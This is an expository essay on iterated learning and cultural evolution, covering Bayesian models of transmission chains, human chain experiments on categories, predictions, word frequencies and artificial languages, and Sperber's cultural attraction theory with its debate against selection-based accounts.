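Learners who sample a hypothesis from the posterior can amplify a bias when they learn from more than one person, so Kirby's lecture goes too far in saying that culture amplifies a bias "if (and only if)" learners pick the best hypothesis. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) shows this in an infinitely large population with two grammars, A and B. Each learner hears a few utterances, each from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, and then samples one grammar from the posterior. Five per cent of utterances reflect the wrong grammar.

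In Smith's equation, when each learner has a prior of 0.6 for grammar A and hears three utterances, one grammar takes over, and the starting proportions determine which. If more than about 45 per cent of the population speaks A at the start, its share rises to 98 per cent. If fewer do, its share falls to about 3 per cent, and nearly everyone speaks the other grammar even though every learner's prior favours A.

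This happens because learners wrongly assume that all the utterances they hear reflect one grammar. If a learner hears two utterances typical of A and one typical of B, the sample is roughly what a population with two speakers of A for every speaker of B would produce. But the learner treats the B utterance as a slip, and on the assumption of a single grammar, the sample favours A by 19 to 1. Learners therefore adopt the majority grammar much more often than that grammar's share of the sample warrants, and the majority grows with each generation.

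Smith varied the prior and the number of utterances, starting each time from an even split. With a prior of 0.51, A's final share was 0.51 with one utterance, 0.55 with two, 0.98 with three and 0.997 with five. More data therefore exaggerates the prior more in this model, whereas less data did so in the model of regular languages. Smith also varied the number of teachers separately from the amount of data. With one teacher and a prior of 0.6, A's final share is 0.6 regardless of the number of utterances. With two teachers, it is 0.82 with two utterances and 0.96 with four.

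In an infinite population, these samplers never lose the influence of their starting point, although they would in a single chain. In a finite population, chance would eventually carry the minority grammar over the threshold, though this could take a very long time if the population is large.

Learners could avoid the mistake by allowing that their teachers may speak different languages. Burkett and Griffiths (2010) modelled learners who hear several teachers and may learn several languages. If these learners expect strongly enough that people around them speak more than one language, the outcome again reflects their inductive biases, as it does in a chain. A master's thesis listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography relaxed some of the model's less realistic assumptions and found that the strength of this expectation still affected the outcome. When the learners had to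 work out the right strength for themselves, the results were inconclusive.

So an observer needs to know which languages learners prefer and how much variety they expect, both of which are part of their prior.

### Chains whose members disagree

If learners in a chain have different priors, the chain usually doesn't settle at the average of those priors. Suppose the learners in the one-signal example are all samplers, but each is equally likely to have a prior for A of 0.5 or 0.99. The average prior is 0.745, but the chain settles at 0.85.

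We can see why by adding up each kind of learner's two switching chances, from B to A and from A to B. The sum measures how much of the previous learner's influence a new learner wipes out. It is 0.36 for a learner with a prior of 0.5, who mostly passes on what the previous learner thought, and 0.93 for a learner with a prior of 0.99, who is likely to adopt A in any case. The endpoint is the average of the priors weighted by these sums:

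```
(0.36 × 0.5 + 0.93 × 0.99) / (0.36 + 0.93) = 0.85
```

Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) simulated a more realistic case in *When extremists win*. Each learner sees ten sentences in an artificial language, some of which follow a grammatical rule, and produces ten more for the next learner. Half the learners mildly favour the rule. They expect 67 per cent of sentences to follow it, with the confidence of someone who has already seen three sentences. The other half expect only 9 per cent to follow it, with the confidence of someone who has seen eleven.

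The average expectation is 38 per cent, but across 100,000 simulated chains of twenty learners, only 27 per cent of sentences followed the rule. Learners with the mild bias followed it 36 per cent of the time, far below the 67 per cent they would have reached in chains made up only of learners with that bias. Learners with the strong bias rose only from 9 to 17.5 per cent.

Navarro and colleagues say that the outcome of such a chain isn't obviously predictable. They tried weighting each prior by the number of imaginary sentences behind it, but the result didn't quite match the chain's average. Weighting each prior by its imaginary sentences' share of all the sentences a learner takes into account, real and imaginary, does give that average. The mild prior counts as three imaginary sentences alongside ten real ones, so its weight is 3/13. The strong prior counts as eleven alongside ten, so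 its weight is 11/21. The weighted average is 27 per cent.

A few learners with a strong bias can shift the whole group. In another simulation, 95 per cent of learners had no bias and 5 per cent were almost certain that the rule always applies, as if they had already seen a hundred sentences that followed it and one that didn't. The rule ended up in nearly 80 per cent of sentences. The weighting just described gives 61 per cent if each learner sees ten sentences and 78 per cent if each sees a hundred. More data increases the minority's influence because it outweighs the majority's mild priors long before it outweighs the minority's strong one.

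When the same population consisted of maximisers, almost everyone adopted the rule by the hundredth generation. An unbiased maximiser takes the proportion in the sample as the best estimate and aims to reproduce it, so the majority does not counteract the steady influence of the biased 5 per cent.

Learners can also differ in how far they trust each other. Navarro and colleagues imagine jurors who vote in turn, each seeing the previous juror's vote. If every juror starts out 60 per cent in favour of the plaintiff and treats the previous vote as 90 per cent reliable, votes for the plaintiff settle at 67 per cent. The jurors all saw the same trial, so when they treat the previous juror's vote as new evidence, they count the trial twice. Replacing half of them with jurors who lean 60 per cent towards the defendant and ignore the previous vote makes the chain favour the defendant, because the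 jurors who ignore others have more influence on the result.

Ferdinand and Zuidema report a result that appears to conflict with this. They simulated generations of several learners with different priors, who pooled their data and passed all of it to every member of the next generation. For samplers, they say, the endpoint was the average of the endpoints that each kind of learner would reach alone. That is correct when opposed biases are equally strong, but not in general. If each generation consists of one sampler with a prior for A of 0.5 and one with a prior of 0.99, and each contributes one signal to the pool, A settles at about 0.89, while the average of the separate endpoints is about 0.75.

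### What an endpoint reveals about the learners

Suppose that, in many long chains, 95 per cent of learners hold A. If the learners are samplers with a shared prior, their prior for A is 0.95. If they are maximisers who each received two signals, it could be anything from just over 0.5 to nearly 0.99. In a large population where each learner has several teachers, the learners might even slightly favour B, with A dominant because it was more common at the start. Or most learners might have no preference, while a few favour A very strongly. The same uncertainty applies to priors that researchers infer from chains of language models.

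It is somewhat safer to infer which hypothesis learners favour than how strongly they favour it, at least in a single chain of similar learners. Dowman and colleagues suggest that the order in which a prior ranks languages often matters more than the size of the differences. But one signal can leave the favoured language in only half the chain, and the ranking of the less favoured languages isn't reliable either. In their figures, a language with two pairs of matching meanings has a slightly higher prior than a language with one pair, yet it ends up rarer when learners see three or six examples. In groups, an uneven final distribution doesn't prove that the learners had a bias. Ferdinand and Zuidema's pooled samplers produced uneven outcomes from a flat prior because of how the hypotheses overlapped in the data they predicted.

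An observer who can run the chains can do better by changing the amount of data that passes between learners. The endpoint should stay the same if the learners are samplers who share a prior and have one teacher each. If it moves, at least one of those assumptions is wrong. The chains must be long enough to converge, which takes longer with more data. A stable endpoint is weaker evidence, because some chains of maximisers also reach the same endpoint with different amounts of data.

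Giving one person the same data several times would also help distinguish samplers from maximisers. Apart from slips and the effects of remembering earlier answers, a sampler's answers should vary and a maximiser's should stay the same. Giving different people the same data before putting them in a chain would show how much their biases differ. In the encyclopedia article *Iterated Learning*, Smith (2025) still lists the effect of mixed biases as an open question and says that outcomes mirror priors exactly only "in some restricted cases". Navarro and colleagues consider chains untenable as a way to measure people's priors when individual differences are large.

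## What chains of human participants have converged on

Researchers who run chains with people can easily check whether different seeds lead to the same endpoint. It is harder to check whether that endpoint matches the participants' prior, because they have to measure the prior without using the chain. If they inferred the prior from the endpoint, the two would match by definition.

### Rising lines

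*The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) describes an early test that the same three researchers published in 2007. Participants learned how the height of one bar depended on the length of another, a task they used again in their 2013 experiment with four and forty examples.

In the 2007 version, 288 students formed 32 "families" of nine generations each. Each student saw 50 pairs of bars, then set the heights for 50 lengths, half of them new, without feedback. Nobody knew that their answers would train the next student. Eight families started with a rising line, eight with a falling line, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairs.

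By the end, 28 of the 32 families were producing a rising straight line. Three had settled on a falling line, and one hadn't settled. At least five of the eight families that started with a falling line had reversed it. That is a higher proportion than in the 2013 chains with forty examples, but the numbers are too small to say that the two results conflict.

The independent evidence about people's prior came from earlier studies of single learners. Rising lines take the least training to learn, and people's first guesses tend to follow one. These studies give a ranking, which the chains matched, but neither source shows how much more probable people think a rising line is. Two of the three families that ended on a falling line had also begun with one, and may have needed longer to leave it. The researchers accepted that they would need much more data to confirm that the chains had reached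 their stationary distribution.

*Homogeneity of Memory Errors* raises a different worry about this experiment.

That paper, which is mainly about how people misremember visual patterns, points out that a relation could spread because it is easier to take in, or because people guess it when they remember nothing. The theorem covers both cases, since a Bayesian learner with no usable data falls back on the prior. But the difference matters for interpreting the endpoint, because people may be willing to give up a default guess at once if they have a clear memory of anything else.

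### Categories

Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, chose a task whose difficulty psychologists had already measured. The stimuli were pictures of amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small, giving eight possible amoebae. A "species" was any four of the eight, and the 70 possible species fall into six types. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had found in 1961 that people learn Type I most easily, then Type II, then Types III to V, which are about equally hard, and finally Type VI.

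Each participant saw two members of a species and chose which of the 15 species containing both they came from. The computer then picked two members of the chosen species to show on the next trial of that chain. Each participant completed six chains of ten rounds alone, one starting from each type. The examples and options stayed on the screen together, so participants had nothing to memorise. In a second experiment, participants saw three members and chose among five species.

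In the first experiment, the chains settled within two or three rounds, whatever type they started from. The researchers estimated the following priors from people's choices.

| Type | What defines the species | Number of species | Share if all were equally likely | Estimated prior, two examples | Estimated prior, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One feature | 6 | 9% | 69% | 65% |
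| II | Two features | 6 | 9% | 14% | 20% |
| III | One feature, with an exception | 24 | 34% | 5% | 4% |
| IV | One feature, with an exception | 8 | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| V | One feature, with an exception | 24 | 34% | 8% | 6% |
| VI | No two members share more than one feature | 2 | 3% | 4% | 4% |

In the first experiment, the proportions in the chains correlated at 0.997 with those predicted by the Bayesian model. The priors in the model came from the same people's choices in the same experiment, so the correlation isn't an independent check on where the chains ended up. It does show that one rule for choosing a species from a set of examples accounts for the whole course of the chains.

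The 1961 difficulty ranking, an independent check, matches the estimated prior for Types I and II but not for Type VI. Type VI species were the hardest to learn, yet together they got slightly more than an even share of the prior, and each came out about six to thirteen times as probable as a species of Type III, IV or V. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible exception.

To deal with inattention, they also left participants out of the main analysis if they classified them as responding at random. This excluded 48 of 117 participants in the first experiment and nine of 73 in the second. Some such step seems reasonable when students take part for course credit. But a participant who thought all 15 species were equally likely would also choose at random, so the procedure removes people with flat priors along with inattentive ones.

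A longer article, *Using Category Structures to Test Iterated Learning* (2008), extended the method to chains in which one participant's response determines what a different participant sees.

### Lifespans, films and pharaohs

*The Wisdom of Individuals* compares people's answers with facts about the world. Participants predicted everyday quantities from a single clue. For example, the computer described a 39-year-old man and asked how old he would be when he died. If the participant said 78, the computer later picked an age at random between 0 and 78 and asked again about a man of that age. The experiment covered eight quantities, including film takings, the length of poems and the reigns of pharaohs, with 20 trials for each. The 35 participants, from universities in Australia and Louisiana, answered questions about all eight in a jumbled order.

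The real distributions differ in shape. Lifespans cluster around a typical value, whereas most films earn little and a few earn a fortune. For six of the quantities, Lewandowsky and colleagues compared the last ten answers in each chain with predictions from a Bayesian sampler whose prior was the real distribution. The match was very close for film takings, poems, lifespans and pharaohs, and looser for film running times and cake baking times.

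This is a better test than the one with amoebae because nobody adjusted the prior to fit the answers. The answers also converged on several different distributions, depending on the question. That counters the objection that people in chains just get tired and drift towards whatever is easiest, since tired participants should have drifted the same way on every question.

The evidence that the seeds stopped mattering is weaker. The researchers counted a chain as converged at the first trial where answers no longer differed significantly between the five seeds, which happened within four trials. But the test could easily have missed a real difference, because only about seven people received each seed for a given quantity and the threshold for significance was a strict 0.0025.

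The chains also helped to rule out a rival theory. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei had suggested that each person remembers only a few cases and answers with the smallest one that exceeds the clue. Someone who remembers deaths at 40, 80 and 84 would answer 80 when asked about a 50-year-old. Once the computer asked about anyone under 40, they would answer 40, and they would keep giving that answer because every later clue would be below 40. Averaged over many people, a single round of such answers can look like good Bayesian prediction, but in a chain each person should get stuck on the smallest case they remember.

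Most people didn't get stuck. For all six quantities, answers in the last ten trials still rose with the clue on average. The rival theory matched the endpoints slightly better than the Bayesian one for poems and lifespans, but much worse for film takings and pharaohs. Lewandowsky and colleagues grant that the results don't rule out a different theory based on memory. If people retrieve a few new cases from a large store each time, with suitable weights, their answers would look the same as a Bayesian sampler's.

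They also concede that they can't observe people's prior separately from how people choose an answer. They can say only that people behave as if they had the correct prior and sampled from the posterior. A different prior combined with a different way of choosing might produce the same answers, as different combinations did in the chains of samplers and maximisers.

The endpoints were accurate because the participants already knew something about films and lifespans. They learned no facts about either from the chain after the seed. A chain that converges on its learners' prior can therefore converge on the truth if the learners acquired an accurate prior elsewhere.

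These were chains within one person, which may differ from chains of several people. In *The evolution of category systems within and between learners*, Ferdinand and Perfors found that people learning categories from their own previous answers tried more varied and more complex categories than chains of different people did. But *Homogeneity of Memory Errors* cites a chain study that found much the same biases within people as between them. Whether the two kinds of chain differ is unsettled, and it matters for a single person's reflection.

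### When the response scale causes the drift

Lewandowsky and colleagues had people type their answers. Other experiments ask people to mark a position on a line, which can introduce a bias unrelated to the topic.

In *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup*, participants passed on percentages for the traits of groups. The values fell from one generation to the next, whether the trait was good or bad and whichever group it described. In a control experiment, other participants marked percentages on the same line, with no groups, traits or chains involved. They placed numbers between 50 and 100 accurately but numbers below 50 too low, by as much as 6.5 points on average for numbers between 30 and 40. The decline in the chains may therefore reflect how people mark percentages on a line rather than an expectation that traits are uncommon.

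An error of that size is easy to overlook in one answer, but it builds up along a chain. The chain did reveal something its participants shared, but it was a habit in how they placed numbers on a line.

The experiments with bars also used a slider, but this kind of bias is a poor explanation for their results. If people set every mark too low, a falling line would move down the screen but still slope downward.

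### One word or two

*The evolution of frequency distributions* (Reali and Griffiths, 2009) shows how a chain can expose a bias that is hard to see in individual learners. Thirty students learned names for six objects. Each object appeared ten times, and most had two names, which came up in different proportions. In the test, students chose between the two names ten times for each object.

On average, participants roughly reproduced the proportions they had heard. When the rarer name had come up 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in ten, they used it 0.9, 1.6, 3.6, 4.7 and 5 times. Only six of the 30 participants used only one name for each object. From these results alone, one would probably conclude that people match probabilities and have no preference for regular languages.

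The researchers then ran the same task with ten families of five students. Names now disappeared quickly, and by the fourth generation every object in every family had just one name.

Part of the explanation is that random variation eventually eliminates one of the names, and the learners' prior then makes it unlikely to return. Reali and Griffiths fitted a prior that favours using one name nearly all the time. A learner with this prior who hears a name six times in ten doesn't tend to use it more often than that. But a sampler who never hears a name has only about a 2 per cent chance of using it again in ten attempts, compared with about 48 per cent under a flat prior.

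Even with the strongest preference for regularity that it allows, the fitted model predicts that samplers would on average still keep about 45 per cent of the original variation after four generations, but these students kept none. Some of them probably did more than sample. One person who settles on a single name is enough to make a family regular, and about a fifth of the students in the first experiment did this. The fitted prior may therefore be a poor measure of what any one student expected, even though the direction of the bias is clear.

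Reali and Griffiths ran another ten families with coin flips to rule out the possibility that chains always eliminate variation, whatever people expect. The experimenter secretly switched to a coin with two identical sides so that the first person in each family saw nine heads and one tail, or the reverse. That person then predicted ten more flips, and these predictions set the proportions the next person saw. In nine of the ten families, the predictions moved back towards an even split. In the tenth, the first person saw nine tails and predicted ten, and the family stayed near that extreme, perhaps because its members decided that the coin was biased.

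The same procedure eliminates variation in names and restores it in coin flips, which is good evidence that the participants' expectations affect the result. Those expectations can be very specific, since people learn about fair coins from experience.

Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, found two separate sources of the bias towards regularisation. People regularise more when they have more to keep track of, and also when the material is linguistic. Both affect how people take in frequencies and how they produce them, but only the effects on production eliminate variation.

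This makes it harder to read the endpoint as a prior. If people know roughly how often each name occurs but overuse the common one when they speak, the bias lies in speaking, a step the theorem assumes is unbiased. The chain still reveals a real tendency, but that tendency isn't quite an expectation about language.

It is also hard to say how people acquired such tendencies. In natural languages, a few words are very common and most are rare, a pattern known as a Zipfian distribution. *A cognitive bias for Zipfian distributions?* describes a chain in which the first story used its test words equally often, and the word frequencies became more uneven as people passed the story on. The experiment was meant to address whether people favour uneven frequencies by nature or because every language they know has them. We can't tell from a chain's endpoint alone, because adult participants start with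 both innate tendencies and experience of language.

### Artificial languages

Kirby, Cornish and Smith introduced the best-known language chains in 2008. According to Carr et al. (2017), each chain began with 27 random strings, one for each combination of three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. Participants learned the language and then typed strings for a selection of pictures, and the next participant learned those strings. Kirby and colleagues add that there was a bottleneck, because each person trained on only part of the language but had to label everything.

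By the tenth participant in one chain, the labels had developed meaningful parts. *Ne-* meant black and *la-* meant blue; *-ho-* meant circle and *-ki-* meant triangle; *-plo* meant bouncing and *-pilu* meant looping. So a bouncing black triangle was *nekiplo*.

A preference for languages that are easy to learn doesn't explain this by itself, because the easiest language to learn has one word for everything. In the 2008 study, when nothing prevented it, one label came to cover many pictures. Labels stayed distinct when the experimenters removed ambiguous ones before passing the language on. In 2015, Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith got a similar result without screening by having participants use the language to communicate, which requires labels that tell a partner which picture is meant.

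Both sets of chains had human learners with presumably similar biases, yet they ended with very different languages. The requirement to keep meanings apart came from the experimenter or from the task. When such a requirement affects what is passed on, the endpoint reflects it as well as the learners' biases, and the theorem about samplers doesn't apply as it stands.

The outcome also depends on how people interact. Kirby and colleagues review experiments with a drawing game, in which one player draws a concept and another guesses it. When the same two people play repeatedly, their drawings turn into simple symbols that outsiders can't interpret. In groups of eight who keep changing partners, the drawings also become simple but are easier for outsiders to understand. In chains, where each drawing goes to someone new, the drawings become more complex and look more like what they represent,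 because a newcomer can't interpret symbols that rely on a shared history.

*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* discusses an objection to using computer simulations to explain the origin of language, which is that the structure may already have been in the learning program. The objection is stronger for human chains, because every adult participant already speaks a language made of reusable parts. The chains show that such people can turn random strings into a structured language without any one of them planning it, but not that people without a language would do the same. Still, speaking a structured language doesn't guarantee this result, since the languages that collapsed into a few words also came from people who spoke one.

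### Colours, rhythms and different populations

Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, compared the colour-naming systems produced by transmission chains with those of real languages. Languages divide up the colours in different ways, but some ways are much more common than others. Participants saw examples of colours with labels from an invented system, then used the labels to classify other colours. As the systems passed from person to person, they came to resemble the ones found across the world's languages.

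Languages could be similar for several reasons, such as how useful their words are or whom people choose to learn from. The experiment left those influences out, and learning biases alone were enough to move the invented systems towards the real ones. This doesn't show that learning biases were the main reason real languages became similar. The participants also already had colour words of their own, which may have shaped what they found natural.

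Endpoints can differ between populations too. Nori Jacoby and colleagues have run chains in which each person taps back a short repeating rhythm, then hears their own tapping as the next rhythm to copy. People from different musical cultures end up with different rhythms. A researcher who tested only one of these populations could find that many seeds led to the same few rhythms and conclude that those rhythms are natural for everyone.

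Two populations can converge on different endpoints without either being mistaken. Lewandowsky and colleagues left the length of marriages out of their analysis because it differs so much between Australia and the United States. If Australians and Americans had converged on different lengths, each group could have been right about its own country. Researchers could check this against marriage statistics, but no such record exists for checking which population has the correct rhythms.

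## Cultural attraction theory

Learners' errors can accumulate in predictable ways even if the learners aren't Bayesian. The French anthropologist Dan Sperber based a theory of culture on this point, which he developed most fully in his 1996 book *Explaining Culture*. He argued that people reconstruct ideas more than they copy them, and that culture stays fairly stable anyway because different people's reconstructions err in similar directions.

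*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a lecturer who misspells a word. A student taking notes recognises the word and spells it correctly. A perfect copyist would have passed the mistake on to anyone who borrowed the notes, so the spelling stays stable here because the student doesn't copy exactly.

Some things are impossible to copy. A child who hears "dog" can imitate the sound but can't observe the meaning. If someone says "what a nice dog" about a terrier, she has to work out for herself that the word also applies to other breeds but not to cats.

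Colour words show how such guesses can agree. A child learning "red" settles on the kind of red that her colour vision makes stand out, rather than the first sample she sees or the average of all of them. The same red stands out to other people, so the word keeps its meaning even if everyone learns it from different samples. No shade of crimson stands out in this way, and people's ideas of "crimson" vary more. Claidière and colleagues suggest that a word like "indigo" can instead keep a stable meaning through a familiar object, such as cloth dyed with indigo.

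### Attractors as patterns of change

An attractor is a region of possible states towards which changes in transmission tend to lead. *What are cultural attractors?* (Buskell, 2017) quotes Sperber's definition, which compares an attractor to a mutation rate. An attractor is a statistical pattern in the probabilities of change and exerts no physical pull.

Suppose cooks learn a dish by tasting someone else's version and then adapt it to their own taste. The dish can be mild, medium or hot.

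| Version tasted | Chance of cooking mild | Chance of cooking medium | Chance of cooking hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Hot | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Medium is the attractor. If every cook starts with the mild version, 50 per cent of dishes are medium after one step, 60 per cent after two and 62 per cent after three. The shares settle at 18.75 per cent mild, 62.5 per cent medium and 18.75 per cent hot, whatever the starting shares.

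Individual cooks do not copy what they taste very faithfully. Even after tasting a medium dish, a cook makes something else 30 per cent of the time, so the chance that ten successive cooks, starting from a medium dish, all make it medium is under 3 per cent. Yet the population as a whole appears to have a settled tradition of medium dishes.

### Causes outside the mind

This table works like the switching rates in a chain of Bayesian learners. Griffiths and Kalish derived their rates from a prior and a likelihood, which is why their chains of samplers converge on the prior. Attraction theorists put no such restriction on what produces the numbers in the table.

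The Bayesian restriction has a consequence that only shows up with three or more states. In the long run, a chain of samplers with a shared prior p(h) switches between any two hypotheses equally often in each direction:

```
p(h) p(h′|h) = Σ_d p(d) p(h|d) p(h′|d)
```

Swapping h and h′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so it must leave the left-hand side unchanged too. The table for the dish has this symmetry, and samplers whose prior for medium was 62.5 per cent could have produced it. A fashion that cycled, with mild tending to become medium, medium tending to become hot, and hot tending to become mild, would lack the symmetry. A researcher who records every step of a chain, not just its endpoint, can therefore sometimes rule out the Bayesian model.

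Now suppose chillies become scarce, so half the dishes that would have been hot come out medium. The cooks' tastes have not changed, but the shares settle at about 19 per cent mild, 73 per cent medium and 8 per cent hot. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that the cooks disliked hot food.

Attraction theorists call causes of this kind ecological factors of attraction, as opposed to psychological ones. The OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of building stone walls without mortar. Every stone poses a new problem, so builders can't learn the technique by imitation and instruction alone. Gravity and the shapes of the stones push builders everywhere towards similar solutions, and differences in local stone help explain why the technique varies.

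Colour vocabularies have ecological causes too. The amount of ultraviolet light in a region and the presence of large bodies of water may affect whether its language has a separate word for blue or one word for blue and green. The colour-naming chains that Xu, Dowman and Griffiths ran didn't include these factors, so they couldn't detect such effects.

Institutions can have the same effect. Buskell repeats the anthropologist Olivier Morin's example of the Manchu haircut, a shaved head with a tight braid at the back. People have suggested that it kept a rider's view clear or that the braid served as a pillow. Whatever its origin, the Qing dynasty made it compulsory on pain of death, so its popularity after that is poor evidence of what people found attractive. Buskell classifies such threats separately, as motivational factors, because they work through people's decisions about what to do.

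A Bayesian model can accommodate some of this. If the cooks know that chillies are scarce and allow for it when they infer the recipe behind a dish, the recipes they infer can still follow their prior, while the dishes they make also reflect the shortage. If they don't allow for it, they will take a dish that was medium because chillies were short as a sign of a medium recipe, and the recipes they infer will shift too.

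### The exchange with Henrich and Boyd

Sperber and his fellow anthropologists Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer used these ideas to criticise a rival tradition, which explains cultural change mainly by selection: some variants spread because people prefer to copy them, or prefer to copy the individuals who have them. They argued that copying is too inaccurate for the effects of such preferences to accumulate, and that strong attractors would outweigh them. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) accept for the sake of argument that copying is inaccurate and attractors are strong, then present three mathematical models in which selection still matters.

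In the first model, everyone has a belief about the Moon somewhere between 0 (it is a conscious being with goals and moods) and 1 (it is a big rock). Mixed views are hard to think, so learners shift them towards one end of the scale. In the simulation, a learner who observes someone below 0.6 adopts a belief halfway between that person's and 0, while a learner who observes someone above 0.6 adopts one halfway between that person's and 1. Learners are also 5 per cent more likely to observe someone at 1 than someone at 0.

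If beliefs start out evenly spread, about 60 per cent of people are on the side that leads to believing the Moon is conscious. Within a few steps nearly everyone is close to 0 or 1, and the attractors have no further effect because both are sinks. Only the 5 per cent preference for the rock still changes what people believe. By Henrich and Boyd's approximate equation, 99 per cent of the population believes the Moon is a rock after about a hundred steps. Selection therefore determines which of the two beliefs made available by the attractors becomes common.

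The second model has two possible beliefs, and learners misread each person they observe 20 per cent of the time. If each learner had only one teacher, a population that all agreed would drop to 80 per cent agreement after one step and soon be evenly split. But if each learner observes ten people and adopts whichever belief seems more common, only about 2 per cent of learners in a population that all agreed would adopt the other belief. Two groups with different beliefs can then stay different indefinitely, even though their members often misread each other. Learners who misread people more often need a larger sample, and Henrich and Boyd use twenty people for an error rate of 30 per cent. At 50 per cent, no sample would be large enough, because learners would only be guessing.

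The third model is about a skill such as making arrows. Everyone in a group of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. They typically fall short by an amount α, but their results vary, and β measures how widely. Average skill rises from one generation to the next if

```
N > e^(α/β − 0.577)
```

When the typical shortfall is five times β, the group needs at least 84 learners, and when it is seven times β, more than 600. Almost everyone copies badly, but in a big enough group someone makes a lucky mistake, and others then copy that person. This result assumes that the shortfall is the same at every level of skill. If people fell further short as the skill moved away from what they found natural, as an attractor would imply, improvement would stop where the shortfall cancelled out the gain from lucky mistakes.

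These mechanisms work only when learners can choose between several people or compare them, so they cannot operate in a simple chain, where each learner has only one predecessor.

In *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, Claidière and Sperber (2007) object that Henrich and Boyd made attraction deterministic, whereas Sperber had always meant it to be probabilistic. People usually move towards an attractor, but sometimes move away from it or end up at a different one. The two beliefs about the Moon would then no longer be sinks.

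Suppose, for illustration, that at each step 4 per cent of the learners who would have believed the Moon is a rock come to believe it is conscious instead, and 1 per cent switch the other way. Without selection, 20 per cent of the population ends up believing the Moon is a rock. With the same 5 per cent preference as before, 43 per cent does. Selection still more than doubles the share, but it no longer determines the outcome alone.

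Claidière and Sperber modelled how many cigarettes people smoke a day, from 0 to 30. In the model, new smokers prefer to learn from people who smoke ten, but their reconstructions tend towards five or 25. Buskell reports that people cluster around five and 25 without this preference, but that adding it shifts the distribution towards ten, where most of the population gathers if the preference is strong enough.

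Claidière and colleagues went further in a 2014 paper, arguing that selection is a special case of attraction. They represent a population by a table of how many new items of each type an existing item adds at the next step. If items add almost only their own type, the table describes ordinary selection. Their example of a different case is how an English-speaking community pronounces the Latin word "data". Each "dar-ta" adds five more of the same and four of "day-ta", which fits English sounds better. Each "day-ta" also adds five of its own kind, but only 0.1 of "dar-ta". Although "day-ta" starts out very rare, it settles at 86 per cent of the population. The two pronunciations reproduce themselves equally well, so the difference comes entirely from how often each produces the other.

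Henrich and Boyd were right that inaccurate copying doesn't rule out selection. Their stronger result, that selection alone determines where a population ends up, depends on nobody ever moving from one attractor to another, which seems unrealistic for most beliefs. According to the OECS, researchers now agree that both selection and attraction can play a part in cultural evolution, but still dispute how important each one is.

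### Do attractors explain anything?

Critics have also called the theory circular. If an attractor is just a type of item that is common and stable, then calling a folktale an attractor doesn't explain why it is common.

Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz (2018), in *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, reply that attractors are what the theory is meant to explain. They compare an attractor to life expectancy, which summarizes when people die but doesn't cause their deaths. The explanation has to come from the factors of attraction. They point out that people used to make the same complaint about natural selection, because "the fittest" are just those that survive. Biologists answer it by saying which trait helped an animal in which conditions, a claim that can turn out to be false.

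This answers the charge only when researchers' evidence for a factor goes beyond the outcome that the factor is supposed to explain. Bayesian explanations have the same weakness, since a prior explains nothing if the endpoint is the only evidence for it.

Buskell finds a different problem, which is that attraction theorists have used "attractor" to mean four things. It can mean a pattern in how individuals change what they learn, a point around which items cluster, a type whose share is growing, or the equilibrium where a population settles. In the dish example, medium fits all four meanings if everyone starts with mild. But if everyone starts with medium, its share falls from 100 to 62.5 per cent while mild and hot become more common. In 2014, Claidière and colleagues defined an attractor as any type whose relative frequency tends to increase, which would make mild and hot the attractors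 here.

The cigarette model separates the meanings in another way. When selection is strong, the smokers cluster at ten cigarettes a day, although their reconstructions still tend towards five and 25. Someone who inferred from a survey of this population that people naturally drift towards ten would be wrong.

### Bloodletting

For centuries, bloodletting was one of the main treatments in Western medicine, though it was useless or harmful for most patients. *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting* (Miton, Claidière and Mercier, 2015) compares three possible explanations for its success: it worked, people trusted the ancient physicians who recommended it, or something about human psychology makes it appealing.

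They first searched eHRAF, a database of ethnographic reports, and found that many unrelated cultures around the world practise bloodletting, which the prestige of Western physicians can't explain. These cultures also use it for different complaints and in different ways, which we wouldn't expect if it had spread because it cured a particular illness.

They then ran transmission chains in the United States, where bloodletting is not an ordinary treatment. Stories about bloodletting lasted longer in the chains than stories about some other common therapies. In another experiment, the original story mentioned only an accidental cut, and retelling could turn it into a story about bloodletting.

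The accidental cut is the better evidence for attraction. A story that merely lasts longer could owe its success to selection, since people may remember it well without changing it. With the accidental cut, participants added a treatment that the original story didn't contain, much as Mesoudi and Whiten's participants added the restaurant. The experiments also provide the independent evidence needed to answer the charge of circularity. They don't settle whether the appeal is universal, because American participants may well have heard of bloodletting from history lessons or films. People will also retell stories about many treatments that they would never accept themselves.

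If the explanation is right, many cultures arrived at the same medical practice without being right about medicine.

### Manners and moral stories

The philosopher Shaun Nichols proposed a similar idea about norms: a norm against something people already find upsetting is more likely to last than a norm against something that doesn't upset them. Nichols (2002) tested this in *On the genealogy of norms* by comparing sixteenth-century etiquette rules that prohibit disgusting acts with other etiquette rules from that century. The rules against disgusting acts were much more likely to have survived.

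Nichols had in mind core disgust, which centres on bodily fluids and contamination and probably depends less on manners than the broader range of things people find disgusting today. Relying on that broader range could have misled him, because a rule that survives may teach people to be disgusted by whatever it forbids. It is harder to exclude the possibility that people kept some of the rules because many disgusting acts also spread disease.

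Nichols expected norms against harming people to last for the same reason as norms against disgusting acts, since harm is also upsetting to witness. If he is right, the argument would bear much more directly on ethics, but which old table manners survived is at best indirect evidence for this.

His evidence also concerns which rules survived, not whether other rules turned into rules about disgust, so selection explains it at least as well as reconstruction does. An experiment by Eriksson and Coultas suggests that disgust can help at several stages of transmission. They separately measured people's willingness to read a story, their success in retelling it, and their willingness to pass it on, and stories with disgusting content did better on all three.

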